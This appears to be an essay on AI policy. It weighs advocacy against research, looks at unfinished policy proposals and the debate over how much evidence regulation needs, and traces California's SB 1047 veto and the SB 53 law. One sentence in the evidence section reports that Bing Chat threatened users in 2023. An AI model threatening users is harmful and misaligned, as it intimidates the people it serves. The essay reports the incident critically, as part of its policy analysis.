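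It is hard to tell how much each conversation achieves. The essay cites a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, which moved people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the median to about the 53rd percentile. The head of CeSIA concludes that advocates have to repeat themselves, preferably with several independent groups making the same point. This is sensible, but if one meeting does so little, one more advocate may also do little unless many others join in. His best counterexample is Canada, where one person from the group ControlAI organised a cross-party group of members of parliament and set off a series of hearings on superintelligence.

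Advocates also have opponents. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, senior officials at the European Commission held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. This is stronger evidence than the staffing ratio because it comes from records of what officials did. It doesn't show what anyone learned in the meetings, but researchers who only publish their work online are clearly competing with people who meet officials.

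The argument is weakest on verification. The head of CeSIA thinks basic methods are good enough to get started. That may be true of simple checks on commercial developers, but most of the verification lists suggest that states couldn't yet use these methods to check what a hostile rival's data centres are computing. If two rival governments suddenly wanted a treaty, the main obstacle would be the lack of verification equipment.

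### Questions that nobody has turned into a bill

Green-Lowe also complains that most research is too far removed from decisions. Officials who make and enforce rules are closest, followed by advocates who persuade officials, people who draft legal text, people who comment on proposals, and theorists who classify risks or raise general questions. Someone arguing over the number of FLOP at which to set a threshold is only commenting, and most open-problem lists would be even further from a decision. If each of the four groups below officials had a 50% chance of influencing the group above it, only one theorist's paper in 16 would affect a rule.

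Researchers can skip some of the steps between research and policy. Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung went from GovAI to jobs where they could directly influence what governments demand. But Green-Lowe's examples of unfinished ideas are persuasive. In 2020 GovAI proposed that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. The proposal included something like tax brackets, but according to Green-Lowe nobody had drafted a clause that a company could add to its charter. He lists eleven such "orphaned" policies.

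He wants researchers to be much more specific, for example by writing that the Department of Energy should hire three people to collect annual reports on where certain chips are. Writing in this much detail forces researchers to find out things that academic papers seldom mention. When CAIP wrote a model bill, it learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology didn't want to host an office that enforced safety rules, so the office had to go elsewhere.

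But drafting also uncovers new research questions, because a specific bill is useful only if its numbers are right. CAIP wanted AI developers to carry insurance but never settled how much. Another proposal on Green-Lowe's list would ban autonomous weapons lighter than 400 grams. He suspects that the number comes from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls, and he asks somebody to find a limit with a better technical basis.

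A similar complaint is that governments had few proposals ready to use when ChatGPT appeared. A practitioner who writes AI policies for public and private organisations replied that off-the-shelf proposals don't really exist, because a workable policy has to take too many local factors into account. But the practitioner agreed that research often fails to reach anyone. By a rough estimate that the practitioner admitted was anecdotal, almost no decision-makers read academic papers. The practitioner said that decision-makers rely on their staff, consultants, newsletters and conferences, and that researchers without experience of large organisations often take a good idea to the wrong person.

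Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, still thinks it is worth preparing policies before governments want them. An accident or a startling new capability could revive governments' interest, and a plan that is politically impossible today might then be useful. She also suggests looking for policies that serve goals besides safety. For instance, a government that can track AI systems' capabilities is better prepared for attacks and can spot commercial opportunities sooner. She insists that the other benefits must be real, because she thinks advocates shouldn't promote a safety policy under false pretences.

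Dafoe argued that any plan for international control written years in advance was almost guaranteed to fail, which seems to count against Whittlestone's advice. But some parts of a proposal, such as a definition of a reportable incident, a tested way to detect one and an estimate of the cost, could stay useful for years, even though the choice of department may change with the next election. Researchers could prepare these parts and leave the rest until they know who is in office. An open-problem list would help more if each entry named the clause of a law that an answer would complete.

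### How much evidence is enough?

The third criticism is of researchers who ask governments to wait for better science. In September 2024, during the dispute over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, 17 academics published a short statement called *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They start from the premise that scientists understand AI's risks poorly, and add that significant legislation may do more harm than good if its writers don't clearly understand those risks. They conclude that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

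In the meantime, the statement calls for more research on risks, transparency requirements for advanced models and an early warning system. It also proposes a blueprint that matches possible events, such as a model gaining a certain capability, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely an event is could still agree on what to do if it happens. This is close to what Whittlestone wants, and is probably the most useful idea in the statement.

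Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours whatever is easy to observe, and that the evidence about AI is biased in several ways. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Effects on society are harder to measure than test scores, and technology companies employ or fund many of the researchers.

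Unprecedented disasters are a particular problem. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time:

0.72^9 ≈ 0.05

The clean record was therefore very weak evidence of safety, although it reassured the engineers. A government that waits for an AI disaster before it regulates would be relying on a similar record.

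Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which exaggerated scientific doubt to delay regulation. They point out that the statement didn't disclose that five of the 17 academics had ties to companies, including Meta and several AI startups. It was later updated with a general note that some authors had other affiliations. The omission was a serious failure in a political document and a good reason to read the statement carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A 2025 version of the argument listed industry ties and warned that people have used appeals to evidence to justify inaction.

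The more useful part of the criticism is its distinction between substantive and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do, such as releasing a certain model. A process rule governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules are how governments get better evidence. They list 15 process measures, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside risk assessments. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States one.

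The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests, because Bommasani and colleagues also support transparency requirements. They disagree most clearly about compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues see no solid evidence for the existing numbers and ask for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues answer that for a process rule, a badly chosen number mostly means extra paperwork. To use invented figures, if a threshold wrongly makes 20 companies register at $50,000 each, the mistake costs $1 million. If the same threshold banned 20 harmless products worth $50 million each, the mistake would cost $1 billion, so it makes sense to demand much stronger evidence for the ban.

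But process rules still depend on some of the research listed in the agendas, such as reliable tests for outside risk assessments and better monitoring for incident reports. Governments can pass these rules before the science is finished, as long as somebody keeps working on it.

### A veto, a report and a law

These arguments came up in California when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The AI policy publication Transformer noted a sudden rise in such language, much of it from critics of the bill who doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. Casper and colleagues also cite the veto as an example of what worries them.

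This time, however, the demand for evidence led to a law. Newsom asked three academic leaders for a report, which was published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a broader view of evidence than the 2024 statement did. They count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harms, and argue that people can know a nuclear weapon would be dangerous without seeing one explode. They recommend policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and reporting of harmful events. Several of these are also on Casper and colleagues' list.

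State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, had already introduced a successor, SB 53. His office amended it to "more closely align" with the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) also highlighted the report in its announcement. This evidence of influence is much better than an advocate's account of a meeting because it comes from the lawmakers' own documents.

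It also connects the law to people who worked on the research agendas. Anka Reuel, who led the 2025 survey of technical problems, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who worked on the call for an evaluation science, belonged to the report's writing group. Anderljung reviewed a draft. They helped answer a question a governor had asked, which is a more direct way to inform a governor than publishing a list of open problems.

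The case doesn't show that research can replace advocacy. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53, and that Meta called it a positive step. One law isn't enough to tell whether the report, the campaign or the companies' approval mattered most. The demand for evidence also had a downside, since the state got its law a year later and in a much narrower form. SB 53 relies mainly on transparency and doesn't require the annual audits that Illinois later adopted. Transparency needs less new science than audits, which may have made it easier to agree on.

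The attention around Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking skills, led to less than the researchers achieved in California. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA says the model helped him discuss cyberattacks with ministers' advisers, but the advisers seldom went on to other dangers and often suspected hype. He admits his organisation made mistakes and was too slow. He had proposals ready, but the California researchers also had a governor who had asked for their advice and a senator with a bill that could include it.
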